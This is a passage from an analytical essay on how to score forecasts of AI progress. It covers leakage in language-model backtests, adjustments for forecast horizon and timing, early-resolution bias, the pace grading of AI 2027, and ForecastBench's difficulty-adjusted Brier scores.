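P(event happens) = Φ(a + b₁ × L(p₁) + b₂ × L(p₂))

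where L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)] and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If b₂ is zero, the second forecast adds nothing once the first is known. If both coefficients are positive, a reader should consult both groups, even if one has the better score.

The test works on forecasts with different issue dates, but the newer forecast will often add information just because it is newer. The test also needs many resolved questions that both groups answered. AI Digest's survey had eleven questions, of which only four asked for a probability and only three resolved, far too few to estimate three coefficients. Adding more benchmarks for the same year would help less than it seems, because one strong model can raise all the scores together.

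*Bias, Information, Noise* presents a model that, given thousands of forecasts, can divide differences in accuracy into systematic error (bias), useful information and random scatter (noise). It uses data from forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Reducing noise mattered surprisingly often. A presentation of the results by INSEAD (2023), a business school, adds that bias mattered more early in a question's life and information more towards the end. The questions were not about AI, but these results are a reason not to assume that the more accurate group must have known more.

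### Private information

A scorer can't tell from a forecast's date what the forecaster had seen inside a company. An OpenAI employee who filled in the survey on December 10, 2024 might already have known o3's FrontierMath score. In a comparison by date, this employee would count as an early forecaster and would probably seem much more skilled than the others.

Comparing how close forecasts came to the outcome requires no correction for access to unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to laboratory staff. The fairest way to compare judgment is among staff with similar access, though few of them publish forecasts and a company may not let them reveal what they have seen. Researchers can at least ask survey respondents whether they have seen relevant unreleased results, without asking for the results.

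The scorer could also compare the employee's forecast from December 10 with outsiders' forecasts from just after the announcement. This works only for secrets that later come out, and the outsiders can also use any other news from the days in between. Another check uses questions where the secret doesn't help. An early look at o3 should improve forecasts of FrontierMath scores but not of public opinion. If laboratory staff beat outsiders by as much on public opinion as on benchmarks, inside knowledge of models probably isn't the main reason for their lead.

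Insiders can sometimes affect the outcome too, as when a manager helps decide when to publish a result. Several survey respondents thought that AI companies would hesitate to report high cybersecurity scores, and the questions about OpenAI's risk levels depended entirely on what OpenAI reported.

### Forecasts made after the event

When a forecast is missing, scorers may be tempted to work out afterwards what the forecaster would have said. Language models make this easy, since a scorer can ask a model to forecast as if the date were December 2024 and use the answer as a reference forecast. Researchers call this a backtest, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which knowledge from after the chosen date can affect the result.

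The selection of questions for a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose a backtest in 2025 uses only resolved questions, and includes one from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The answer can't be "yes", because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Backtests can avoid this problem by including only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer. For AI milestones, this means leaving out "by 2030" questions that have already resolved "yes", because those that will resolve "no" are still open.

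Search engines are another source of leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports Google searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with results restricted to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page had a major leak of later information, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. Some pages had been updated but kept their old dates, and others showed current headlines in a sidebar. On 93 questions for which a page gave the answer, a language model scored 0.24 when it saw only clean pages and 0.11 when it saw the pages with major leaks.

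Researchers can add further barriers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a second model to screen date-filtered results, sets date limits on other tools and blocks websites that reveal how questions resolved. Paleka and colleagues point out that even a perfect screen may remove a page that originally contained evidence for the wrong answer, which a real forecaster would have had to weigh.

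A model may also remember the outcome from its training. The official cutoff date doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later, so Paleka and colleagues suggest adding a buffer of a few months or, more strictly, using only events after the model's release. Even a vague memory can greatly improve a score. Suppose a model would forecast 30% without any memory of the outcome, but a vague memory raises its forecast to 65%, and the event happens. Its Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.12, which is 75% of the improvement it would get from remembering the outcome perfectly.

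Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff is an unreliable way to detect leaks. Four of the five leading models they tested did better on older questions, as they would if outcomes had leaked, although every question had resolved after training ended. They did better because their training data was more relevant to the months just after the cutoff than to later ones. To measure a leak, the scorer needs a comparison from outside the backtest, such as a similar model that can't have had access to the outcomes.

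People who reconstruct their own forecasts have the same problem, and they can't be retrained. Cotra had predicted about $17 billion for the survey's revenue question, a little over half the outcome. Looking back a year later, she first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. She then realized that she must have multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth rate, which made the annualized figure the right comparison. Total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion, so a scorer who accepted her first explanation would have wrongly recorded the forecast as nearly perfect.

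## Allowing for how far ahead a forecast was made

In real data, long-range forecasts sometimes score better than short-range ones, even though a forecast for 2040 should be harder to get right than one made on the same day for next spring. That expected difference in difficulty makes it natural to allow for worse scores at longer horizons.

### Distant questions that look easy

In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Dillon (2021) examined 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record probabilities. The last column below gives the score these forecasts would have earned if they had been perfectly calibrated, meaning that 20% of the events given a 20% chance happened, and so on.

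| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The scores improve with distance, but so does the last column, by almost the same amount. The improvement came from forecasters giving more extreme probabilities, mostly low ones, rather than from greater skill at predicting the distant future. A calibrated forecast of 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Many long-range questions asked about things that probably wouldn't happen, so low probabilities were more common. In the samples behind Dillon's calibration charts, 44% of the forecasts more than five years ahead were below 10%, compared with 27% of those less than a year ahead.

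Dillon suspects an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose there are two kinds of question, close calls and long shots:

| | Close calls | Long shots | Mix | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month ahead | 0.16 | 0.04 | 80 close calls, 20 long shots | 0.14 |
| Five years ahead | 0.24 | 0.05 | 20 close calls, 80 long shots | 0.09 |

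Accuracy falls with distance on both kinds of question, yet the overall score improves.

On Metaculus, by contrast, accuracy fell at longer horizons. Dillon scored the community forecast on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions and got 0.151 for horizons of less than a year, and 0.167 and 0.169 for two groups with longer horizons. Many questions stayed open long enough for Dillon to score them at several horizons, so they appear in more than one group, which probably makes the groups more alike than those on PredictionBook. The decline is small, and there is little data on very long horizons. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found only eight questions that it could score five years before they resolved.

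On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap was larger for forecasts made further ahead. The corrections that Dillon fitted to the PredictionBook data lower a 50% forecast to 45% if it was made less than a year ahead, and to 32% if it was made more than five years ahead. Dillon advises against applying them to other forecasts, and they could easily move AI forecasts in the wrong direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had expected too little progress.

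### Skill scores

The standard remedy is a skill score, which applies the comparison with a reference forecast to Brier scores:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference forecast's Brier score)

Comparing a forecast with a reference forecast made equally far ahead allows for how hard the questions were, because both are scored on the same ones. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions about next spring, where the reference scores 0.12, and another has a Brier score of 0.18 on questions about 2030, where the reference scores 0.24. The first has the better Brier score, but the second has the better skill score, because its Brier score is 25% lower than the reference's, compared with 17% for the first.

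A simple reference is the share of earlier questions with the same horizon that resolved "yes". If that share is 40% for three-month questions and 10% for five-year ones, and the new questions resolve in the same proportions, the reference scores 0.24 on the first and 0.09 on the second. If an AI milestone has no earlier questions like it, the scorer can use a constant hazard. A hazard of 5% a year gives a 5% chance within one year and a 40% chance within ten. Choosing 5% rather than 2% or 10% is itself a forecast, so the scorer should try more than one value.

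The scorer should average the Brier scores before dividing them to get a skill score. If the reference forecast is 5%, a forecaster gives 10% and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.01, so the forecaster's skill score is −300%. A few minor errors like this would dominate an average of skill scores calculated separately for each forecast.

Skill scores still aren't directly comparable across horizons. They measure how much a forecaster improved on the reference, but nobody knows how much improvement was possible. Ten years ahead, there may be very little anyone could know beyond the reference, so a 5% improvement could take more skill than a 20% improvement one month ahead.

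### Errors as ratios of times

For forecasts of a date, the scorer can divide the wait that a forecaster expected by the actual wait. Suppose that a milestone arrives in mid-2025. A forecaster who gave a median of mid-2040 in mid-2016 expected a wait of 24 years, and the actual wait was 9. A forecaster who gave a median of mid-2030 in mid-2022 expected a wait of 8 years, and the actual wait was 3. Both expected about 2.7 times the actual wait, although the newer forecast looks three times as accurate if the scorer compares their errors of 15 and 5 years.

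The two forecasts also imply the same chance that the milestone would arrive by mid-2025. With a constant hazard, the chance of arrival within t years is 1 − 0.5^(t/m), where m is the median wait. This gives 1 − 0.5^(9/24) for the older forecast and 1 − 0.5^(3/8) for the newer one, which are both 23%. But the forecasts differ over the three years that both cover. Given that the milestone hadn't arrived by mid-2022, the older forecast implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(3/24), or 8%, that it would arrive by mid-2025, compared with 23% for the newer one.

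| Measure | Mid-2016 forecast | Mid-2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 15 years | 5 years |
| Expected wait divided by actual wait | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Chance of arrival by mid-2025, from the issue date | 23% | 23% |
| Chance of arrival from mid-2022 to mid-2025, if not before | 8% | 23% |

The tie doesn't depend on assuming a constant hazard. Under a log-normal curve with a σ of 0.9, both forecasts give 14% from their issue dates, but over the three years they share, the older gives 8% and the newer 14%. Any curve that stretches in proportion to the median will produce the same tie.

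The newer forecast would have been more useful to someone making plans in 2022, so the last row is the right one for judging usefulness at that time. It is a poor test of the forecasters' judgment, because the newer forecaster had six more years of evidence. The ratio is fairer if errors grow in proportion to distance, but that is an assumption, and it is generous to people who look far ahead. Todd judged that company leaders' forecasts held up fairly well if one read "six months" as six to 18 months. Being off by a factor of up to three may seem forgivable in a six-month forecast, but the same factor would let a ten-year forecast be 20 years late.

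Ratios of predicted to actual wait can also exaggerate small errors close to the event. Suppose a forecaster keeps predicting mid-2030 for a milestone that arrives in mid-2025. The error is always five years, but the ratio is 1.6 for a forecast made in mid-2016, 2.7 for one made in mid-2022 and 6 for one made in mid-2024. The forecaster deserves some of this penalty for ignoring eight years of news. But someone who expects a release in three weeks and sees it in one has a ratio of 3, which is worse than the mid-2022 forecast's, for an error of only two weeks. A scorer can leave out forecasts with a very short actual wait, or treat any wait shorter than, say, three months as three months.

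The scorer should average the logarithms of the ratios, so that expecting a third of the actual wait counts as much as expecting three times the actual wait. If the milestone hasn't arrived yet, the scorer can only put an upper limit on the ratio of expected to actual wait. For example, someone who said four years ago that the milestone was two years away expected at most half the actual wait.

### Scoring one year at a time

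The hazard offers a way to score milestones that haven't arrived. Instead of asking a single question about the whole wait, the scorer asks each year whether the milestone arrived in that year, given that it hadn't arrived before. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the forecaster's hazards for successive years, the log score is

arrived in year k: ln(1 − h₁) + … + ln(1 − hₖ₋₁) + ln(hₖ)

not arrived after k years: ln(1 − h₁) + … + ln(1 − hₖ)

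The first sum equals the logarithm of the forecaster's probability that the milestone would arrive in year k, and the second equals the logarithm of their probability that it would not have arrived by then. So a censored milestone also gets a proper score, without the scorer having to guess when it will arrive.

In the worked example, the yearly hazards are 2.8% for the older forecast and 8.3% for the newer one. Over the shared years the log scores are:

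| Year ending | Arrived? | Mid-2016 forecast | Mid-2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | No | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Mid-2024 | No | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Mid-2025 | Yes | −3.56 | −2.49 |
| Total | | −3.62 | −2.66 |

If the milestone had still not arrived by mid-2025, the totals would be −0.09 and −0.26, and the older forecast would be slightly ahead. Forecasters who expected early arrival lose a few points each year the milestone doesn't arrive, while those who expected a long wait lose many points when it does. A forecaster who gave a hazard of zero loses nothing until the milestone arrives, and then scores minus infinity.

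Yearly scoring also lets the scorer compare forecasts at the same distance from their issue dates, but this can mislead when there is only one milestone. Over their first three years, the older forecast scores −0.09 and the newer one scores −2.66. The older forecast looks far better only because the milestone did not arrive between 2016 and 2019. When two forecasts have different issue dates, the scorer can match either their horizons or the calendar years they cover, but not both. Matching by horizon is more reasonable with dozens of milestones spread over many years, because eventful and uneventful years partly cancel out.

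Total scores depend on the length of the time steps, so a score calculated in months can't be compared with one calculated in years. If a forecaster gave only a median, the scorer has to choose a curve to get the hazards, and should check whether another curve changes the result.

### Forecasts revised over time

On a site like Metaculus, people can revise a forecast until the question closes, so one person can make forecasts at many horizons on the same question. Researchers who study forecasting tournaments have usually averaged a person's Brier score over the days on which they had a forecast in place. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that this method rewards waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. A few studies gave latecomers the other forecasters' average score for the days they missed, but the average forecaster also improves as news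 arrives, so this method also rewards waiting.

Their alternative is the time-weighted Brier score:

time-weighted Brier score = Σ wₜ(pₜ − o)² / Σ wₜ

The sum covers every day t that the question was open, and the weights wₜ rise over time because a late error is harder to excuse than an early one. In the simplest version, wₜ = t, so day 60 counts twice as much as day 30. On a yes-or-no question, a day with no forecast counts as a forecast of 50%.

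Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens:

| Forecaster | Only days with a forecast | Every day, equal weights | Every day, linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for 50 days, then 90% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 90% for 50 days, then 30% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 90% for the last 10 days only | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The usual method gives the latecomer a very good score and doesn't distinguish between the first two. The linear weights strongly favor the person who ended up right.

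One objection is that early accuracy is worth more, since people need time to act on a forecast. Schuler and colleagues answer that if questions get easier over time, someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky, and luck won't help with the next decision. This is convincing if the aim is to measure ability. But a government that wants several years' warning of an AI milestone needs forecasts that are accurate years ahead, and a score that gives most of its weight to the final months doesn't measure that.

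Schuler and colleagues tested several weightings on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. They recommend the linear one as the default because it gave superforecasters better scores than the other rules did. However, the organizers had picked the superforecasters for their good Brier scores, which weakens this evidence. Schuler and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew each forecaster's true ability. Scores that allowed for timing tracked ability better than the ordinary Brier score did, but the simulations assumed that abler people start forecasting sooner, which favors such scores.

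Earlier research found that training in probability and working in teams made people more accurate, but perhaps neither helps once the score accounts for when each forecast was made.

Square-root weights, which rise quickly and then level off, suit questions where most of the evidence comes early. Exponential weights, wₜ = eᵗ, suit outcomes that stay uncertain until the last moment. But with t in days, they give the final day 63% of the total weight, so a scorer would need a very good reason to use them for AI.

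AI milestones bring a further complication. A question about whether AI will do something by December 31 closes early if the answer is "yes", but can't close early if it is "no". Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the event will happen during a year, and knows that if it does, it will be on day 100. The first day's forecast then counts for 1/100 of the score if the answer is "yes" and only 1/365 if it is "no". The report that minimizes the expected score for that day is

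(0.3 / 100) / (0.3 / 100 + 0.7 / 365) = 61%

So an honest 30% gets a worse expected score than an exaggerated 61%, and with linear weights a report of 85% gets the best expected score. A weighted score is proper only if the weights don't depend on the outcome. The scorer can meet this condition by averaging over the full scheduled period and counting each day after an early "yes" as an error of zero.

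### Models that include time to resolution

A scorer who uses fixed weights assumes that every question gets easier at the same rate. With enough data, the scorer can estimate the rate instead. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used 188 geopolitical questions from a 2018 tournament, in which 326 people chose which questions to forecast and when. On questions that lasted at least 12 weeks, average accuracy rose steadily as resolution approached.

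They first convert each Brier score to a scale that suits a regression:

z = Φ⁻¹(1 − √Brier score)

For a yes-or-no question, the part in parentheses is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A forecast of 50% gives a z of zero, and higher is better. Their simpler model is then

z = overall average + forecaster's skill + question's easiness + slope × ln(time to resolution) + error

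with a separate slope for each question. Suppose z falls by 0.2 for each unit of ln(weeks). One person gives 60% to the right answer 12 weeks ahead, and another gives 70% to it two weeks ahead. Their z values are 0.25 and 0.52, so the second looks better. Adding back the effect of time gives 0.25 + 0.2 × ln(12) = 0.75 for the first and 0.52 + 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.66 for the second, which puts the first ahead.

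A more elaborate model, adapted from educational testing, lets accuracy level off at long and short distances, and lets some questions reveal more about skill than others. (The question terms in both models are a form of difficulty adjustment.)

A good measure of skill should give similar results on different questions. Himmelstein and colleagues compared people's scores on the first 94 questions to resolve with their scores on the other 94. The correlation was 0.36 for a simple measure that ignored time, 0.40 for the model above and 0.36 for the elaborate one. They conclude that allowing for time improves the measurement of skill, though the gain on this test is small.

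The main difficulty with AI forecasts is that they can look much further ahead than the questions in this tournament, which were open for 68 days on average. A slope estimated over a few weeks may work tolerably for benchmark questions that close within a year, but using it to compare a one-year forecast of AGI with a 20-year one would be guesswork. The models also need many people to forecast the same question at different times before it resolves, and few AI milestones have such forecasts outside the large forecasting sites.

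### The early-resolution bias

Milestones that arrive soon are the first that anyone can score. Suppose forecasters estimate the probability that each of 100 milestones will arrive within five years, and the true hazard is 10% a year for all of them. One forecaster knows this and says 41% every time, while another believes the hazard is 20% a year and says 67%.

| Scoring date | Questions resolved | Forecaster who is right | Forecaster who expects speed |
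|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 27, all "yes" | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| After 5 years | 100 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

After three years, the only resolved questions are those whose milestones have arrived, because a question can't resolve "no" before its deadline. The forecaster who expected too much therefore looks much better, and would look better still by saying 99%. Measuring errors in years has the same flaw, because only milestones that have arrived have a measurable error.

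Lists of public predictions can have the opposite bias, because people who expect rapid progress tend to name near dates, and those deadlines pass first. The four misses that AI Forecast Ledger had recorded by September 2026 included forecasts that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger doesn't count another six forecasts until they are settled. Someone who said in 2025 that AGI would take until 2045 can't be marked wrong for being too early until then, although AGI could arrive sooner and show that their date was too late.

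The same delay affects a single forecaster's record. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* grades the predictions in a series of essays by the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. It leaves AGI by 2027 "open" and an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 "pending", so its grades to date are for less dramatic claims.

The simplest way to avoid this bias, as with backtests, is to score only the questions whose deadline has passed. Levermore did something similar by scoring all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey at one cut-off date. But selecting by deadline discards recent evidence, which matters when people care about forecasts for 2030. Scoring year by year uses that evidence without the bias, because a milestone that hasn't arrived contributes a score for every year in which it could have arrived.

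### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* grades its scenario with a measure that resembles the ratio of times. For each predicted quantity, the measure is the estimated pace of actual change as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it that October, after about six months, so the actual pace was well under half of the scenario's.

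Lifland and Kokotajlo reached their February 2026 figure of roughly 65% by grouping 15 predictions into categories. The averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do. That reason is sensible, but the choice of average changes the result by more than the headline figure changed over the next six months.

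In August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method, and used 75% as its working figure. To turn a pace into a date, it stretches the rest of the scenario:

new date = start + (scenario's date − start) / pace

The scenario starts in April 2025 (2025.25) and reaches the Automated Coder at the beginning of 2027, which is 1.75 years later.

| Grading | Pace | Implied date of the Automated Coder |
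|---|---|---|
| February, across categories | 58–66% | Late 2027 to spring 2028 |
| February, mean of single predictions | 75% | Mid-2027 |
| February, median of single predictions | 84% | Spring 2027 |
| August, full range | 70–90% | Spring to autumn 2027 |
| August, working figure | 75% | Mid-2027 |

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the two gradings cover different predictions. In August the group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and began estimating AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. One of the dropped predictions was for SWE-bench Verified. The scenario's figure for mid-2025 was 85%, but the best score was 74.5%. Dropping this prediction probably raised the average, because progress had fallen well short of it.

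Results for single items can be just as sensitive to choices. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the AI Futures Project's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published trajectory, which contained an error. The estimated speedup of AI research was far behind schedule, mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. The speedup may have grown about as fast as expected from that lower starting point, and the project acknowledges that "pace" is a less natural description in such a case.

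The measure is useful for following a detailed scenario before its main events are due, and Kokotajlo uses it as one input to his own forecasts. But it isn't a probability score, and a pace of 75% doesn't mean the forecast was 75% accurate. The scenario describes one path (2027 was its authors' most likely year, with later medians), and the calculation doesn't include how confident they were in it. Someone who gave the path a 5% chance would get the same grade as someone who gave it 60%. The measure therefore isn't proper either, since it can't reward people for reporting what they believe.

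This measure of pace can compare one scenario with another. Suppose a rival scenario had predicted exactly half the speed of *AI 2027* on the same quantities. If progress ran at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, it would be at 130% of the rival's, and the rival would be closer to the actual pace in natural logarithms (off by 0.26, against 0.43). At 75%, *AI 2027* would be closer (0.29 against 0.41). A different method of averaging can therefore change which scenario scores better.

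The result also depends heavily on what the scorer measures. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario took 24 months to reach that point and reality took 19, so reality moved at about 126% of the scenario's pace. Three months earlier, the closely related estimate of research speedup had been far behind the scenario.

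Less than two weeks later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared levels and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's figures for the length of task AI could complete were 111 times what OpenAI reported from its internal work and 114 times what Google reported. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings. If task length doubled every four months, that would put reality 27 months behind a scenario that was only 19 months old. So at that rate, slow progress alone can't explain the gap, and part of it must come from comparing benchmark tasks with messier work inside companies. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that benchmark results carry over to real research, but it doesn't measure how fast AI is progressing.

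Lifland and colleagues report that in August, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If AI was speeding up progress that much, the forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92 and a log score below −3.2. It isn't certain that it was, since METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and only part of that acceleration is due to AI.

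## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A good Brier score, like a good hit rate, may only mean that the forecaster chose easy questions. It is easy to predict whether a sepsis vaccine will exist by next month, for example, but hard to predict stock prices better than chance. Scores can depend far more on the questions than on the forecaster. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 12 versions of an AI forecasting system answered the same 400 questions about five times each. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions for less than 3%. The rest came from randomness between attempts and from versions doing well on particular questions.

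Average scores on different questions are therefore not comparable, even when the questions come from the same source. The same paper's best system scored about 72 out of 100 on one sample from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, and about 69 on a much larger sample. That difference is about as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best AI system on the benchmark in March 2026.

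### Scoring the shared questions

The simplest correction is to score only the questions that both forecasters answered. Three AI systems in the paper show how much this can matter. BLF, the system the paper proposes, answered one set of questions from October 2025 and another from November. xAI's Grok answered only the October set, and Foresight only the November set. The scores use the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50.

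| | October questions | November questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 | 73.3 |
| Grok | 70.5 | | 70.5 |
| Foresight | | 69.3 | 69.3 |

Grok's overall score is 1.2 points better than Foresight's, even though Grok had the harder questions. When each is compared with BLF on the questions it answered, Grok is 1.4 points behind and Foresight is 5.6 behind, which suggests a difference of about 4.2 points between them.

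The result also depends on the go-between. A simple non-AI method based on market prices and the historical frequency of similar events scored 69.0 in October and 70.8 in November. With this method as the go-between, the difference between Grok and Foresight is about 2.9 points.

Scoring forecasters only on the questions they have in common is the best method when there are enough such questions, but it discards their other forecasts. The questions that many people answer may also be unusually easy, and some pairs of forecasters have no questions in common.

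### Scoring relative to others

Relative scores keep more of the data by comparing each forecast with other forecasts on the same question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of all the systems that answered. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of the preceding 11 forecasts, each by a different person. Comparing against recent forecasts removes most of the advantage of answering late. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the others.

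The main weakness is that the result depends on who else answered the same questions. A forecaster who answers questions that attract superforecasters will look worse than an equally good forecaster who competes with beginners.

Some researchers also divide by the standard deviation of the scores on each question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) does this because people can pick easy questions, and *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) does it to compare groups across 398 questions of unequal difficulty. Dividing stops a few questions with widely scattered scores from dominating the average, but it can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe.

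Suppose three people forecast 10%, 20% and 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes an error count about four times as much when the event doesn't happen. If a scorer uses these figures to standardize the score of a fourth person who believes the chance is 20%, that person gets the best expected score by reporting 6%. Subtracting the others' average score without dividing leaves 20% as the best report, because the forecaster can't change the amount subtracted.

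Another option is to report separate scores for easy and hard questions. *Evolving with Open Worlds* measures difficulty by how uncertain the average forecast was, without using the outcome. If "hard" meant that most forecasters got the question wrong, the hard group would consist of surprises, and whoever made the strangest forecasts would probably look best in it.

### Filling in missing forecasts

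A scorer can also fill in the missing forecasts and compare everyone on the full set. Entering 50% for each missing forecast penalizes people for not answering. ForecastBench does this, but it ranks only AI models that answered at least 95% of the questions. The penalty can still matter. Market prices on its questions have a Brier score of about 0.077, so a forecaster who matches the market but skips 5% of the questions scores worse by 0.05 × (0.25 − 0.077) ≈ 0.009, which is half the margin by which the superforecasters beat the market.

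When more forecasts are missing, the penalty for them can outweigh all other differences in the scores. In early experiments for *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the model Kimi K2.5 submitted forecasts for 6.2% of market questions in one version of the system and 82.4% in another. The second version seemed to forecast much better, largely because the first so often received the default forecast of 50%. The paper leaves these results out.

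Filling in a missing answer with the other forecasters' average does not lower the score of an average forecaster. It is fairer to people who never saw the question, but it lets poor forecasters improve their scores by skipping questions. For public figures, who were never asked most of the questions, a method that leaves missing answers blank is preferable.

### Estimating skill and difficulty together

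A two-way fixed-effects model does this by estimating how good each forecaster is and how hard each question was at the same time:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

Suppose forecaster A answers questions 1 and 2, and forecaster B answers questions 2 and 3. The figures in parentheses are the model's estimates of the missing Brier scores.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average of actual scores | Average of all three |
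|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.25 | (0.58) | 0.205 | 0.33 |
| B | (0.07) | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 0.24 |

A has the better average, but B did better on question 2, the only one they both answered. The average score on that question is 0.205, so A's effect is +0.045 and B's is −0.045. Subtracting A's effect from A's score on question 1 gives a difficulty of 0.115, and subtracting B's effect from B's score on question 3 gives 0.535. The model then predicts that B would have scored 0.115 − 0.045 = 0.07 on question 1 and that A would have scored 0.535 + 0.045 = 0.58 on question 3. With these predictions included, B's average over all three questions is better than A's by 0.09.

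With more forecasters, a computer starts from the average score on each question and works out how far above or below it each forecaster usually scores. It then adjusts each question's average for which forecasters answered it, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. The first pass gives a simple relative score, which here puts B ahead by only 0.045 because questions 1 and 3 were each answered by one forecaster, who is compared only with themselves.

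B's whole advantage comes from one question, which the average over three obscures. If A and B had shared no question, other forecasters would have been needed to connect them, as BLF connects Grok and Foresight. The model also assumes that B's advantage is the same on every question, which can't be true, because nobody can do 0.09 better than A on a question where A scores 0.02.

Item response models, which researchers first developed for comparing school students, relax this assumption. In a common version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

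P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how well the question separates able people from less able ones. Suppose b is 0 and two people have abilities of 1 and 0. If a is 2, their chances are 88% and 50%. If a is 0.2, they are 55% and 50%, so the answers reveal very little about who is better. Questions about stock prices would probably get a low a.

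For forecasts, the model has to predict a graded score instead of whether an answer is right or wrong. It also needs a lot of overlapping data to estimate its extra parameters. Himmelstein and colleagues tried an elaborate model of this kind, and it did worse than their simpler one. For AI milestones, a few dozen people may have answered a few questions each, so even fixed effects are hard to estimate well.

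### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests forecasts made by AI systems on general questions, not forecasts about AI. Every two weeks, it releases 250 "dataset" questions, such as whether there will be more riots in the Philippines than usual, and 250 "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether the US will report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu by a given date. Market and dataset scores count equally.

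At first, everyone answered the same questions, and the benchmark used ordinary Brier scores. These were no longer comparable once new models began answering new questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describes the replacement, a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101, although the two had answered no questions in common.

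For dataset questions, the adjustment is a two-way fixed-effects model. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. (Whether such a price is anyone's real probability doesn't matter here, because it serves only as a reference forecast.) Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post that recalculated the scores from the benchmark's code and data, sets out the arithmetic:

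adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score + C

C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of market questions, and adding it puts the result back on the usual scale. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, a margin of −0.017. Adding August's C of 0.077 gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.060.

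The institute tested the method with simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Dominus reports that the difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with ability, compared with 0.81 for a relative score and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

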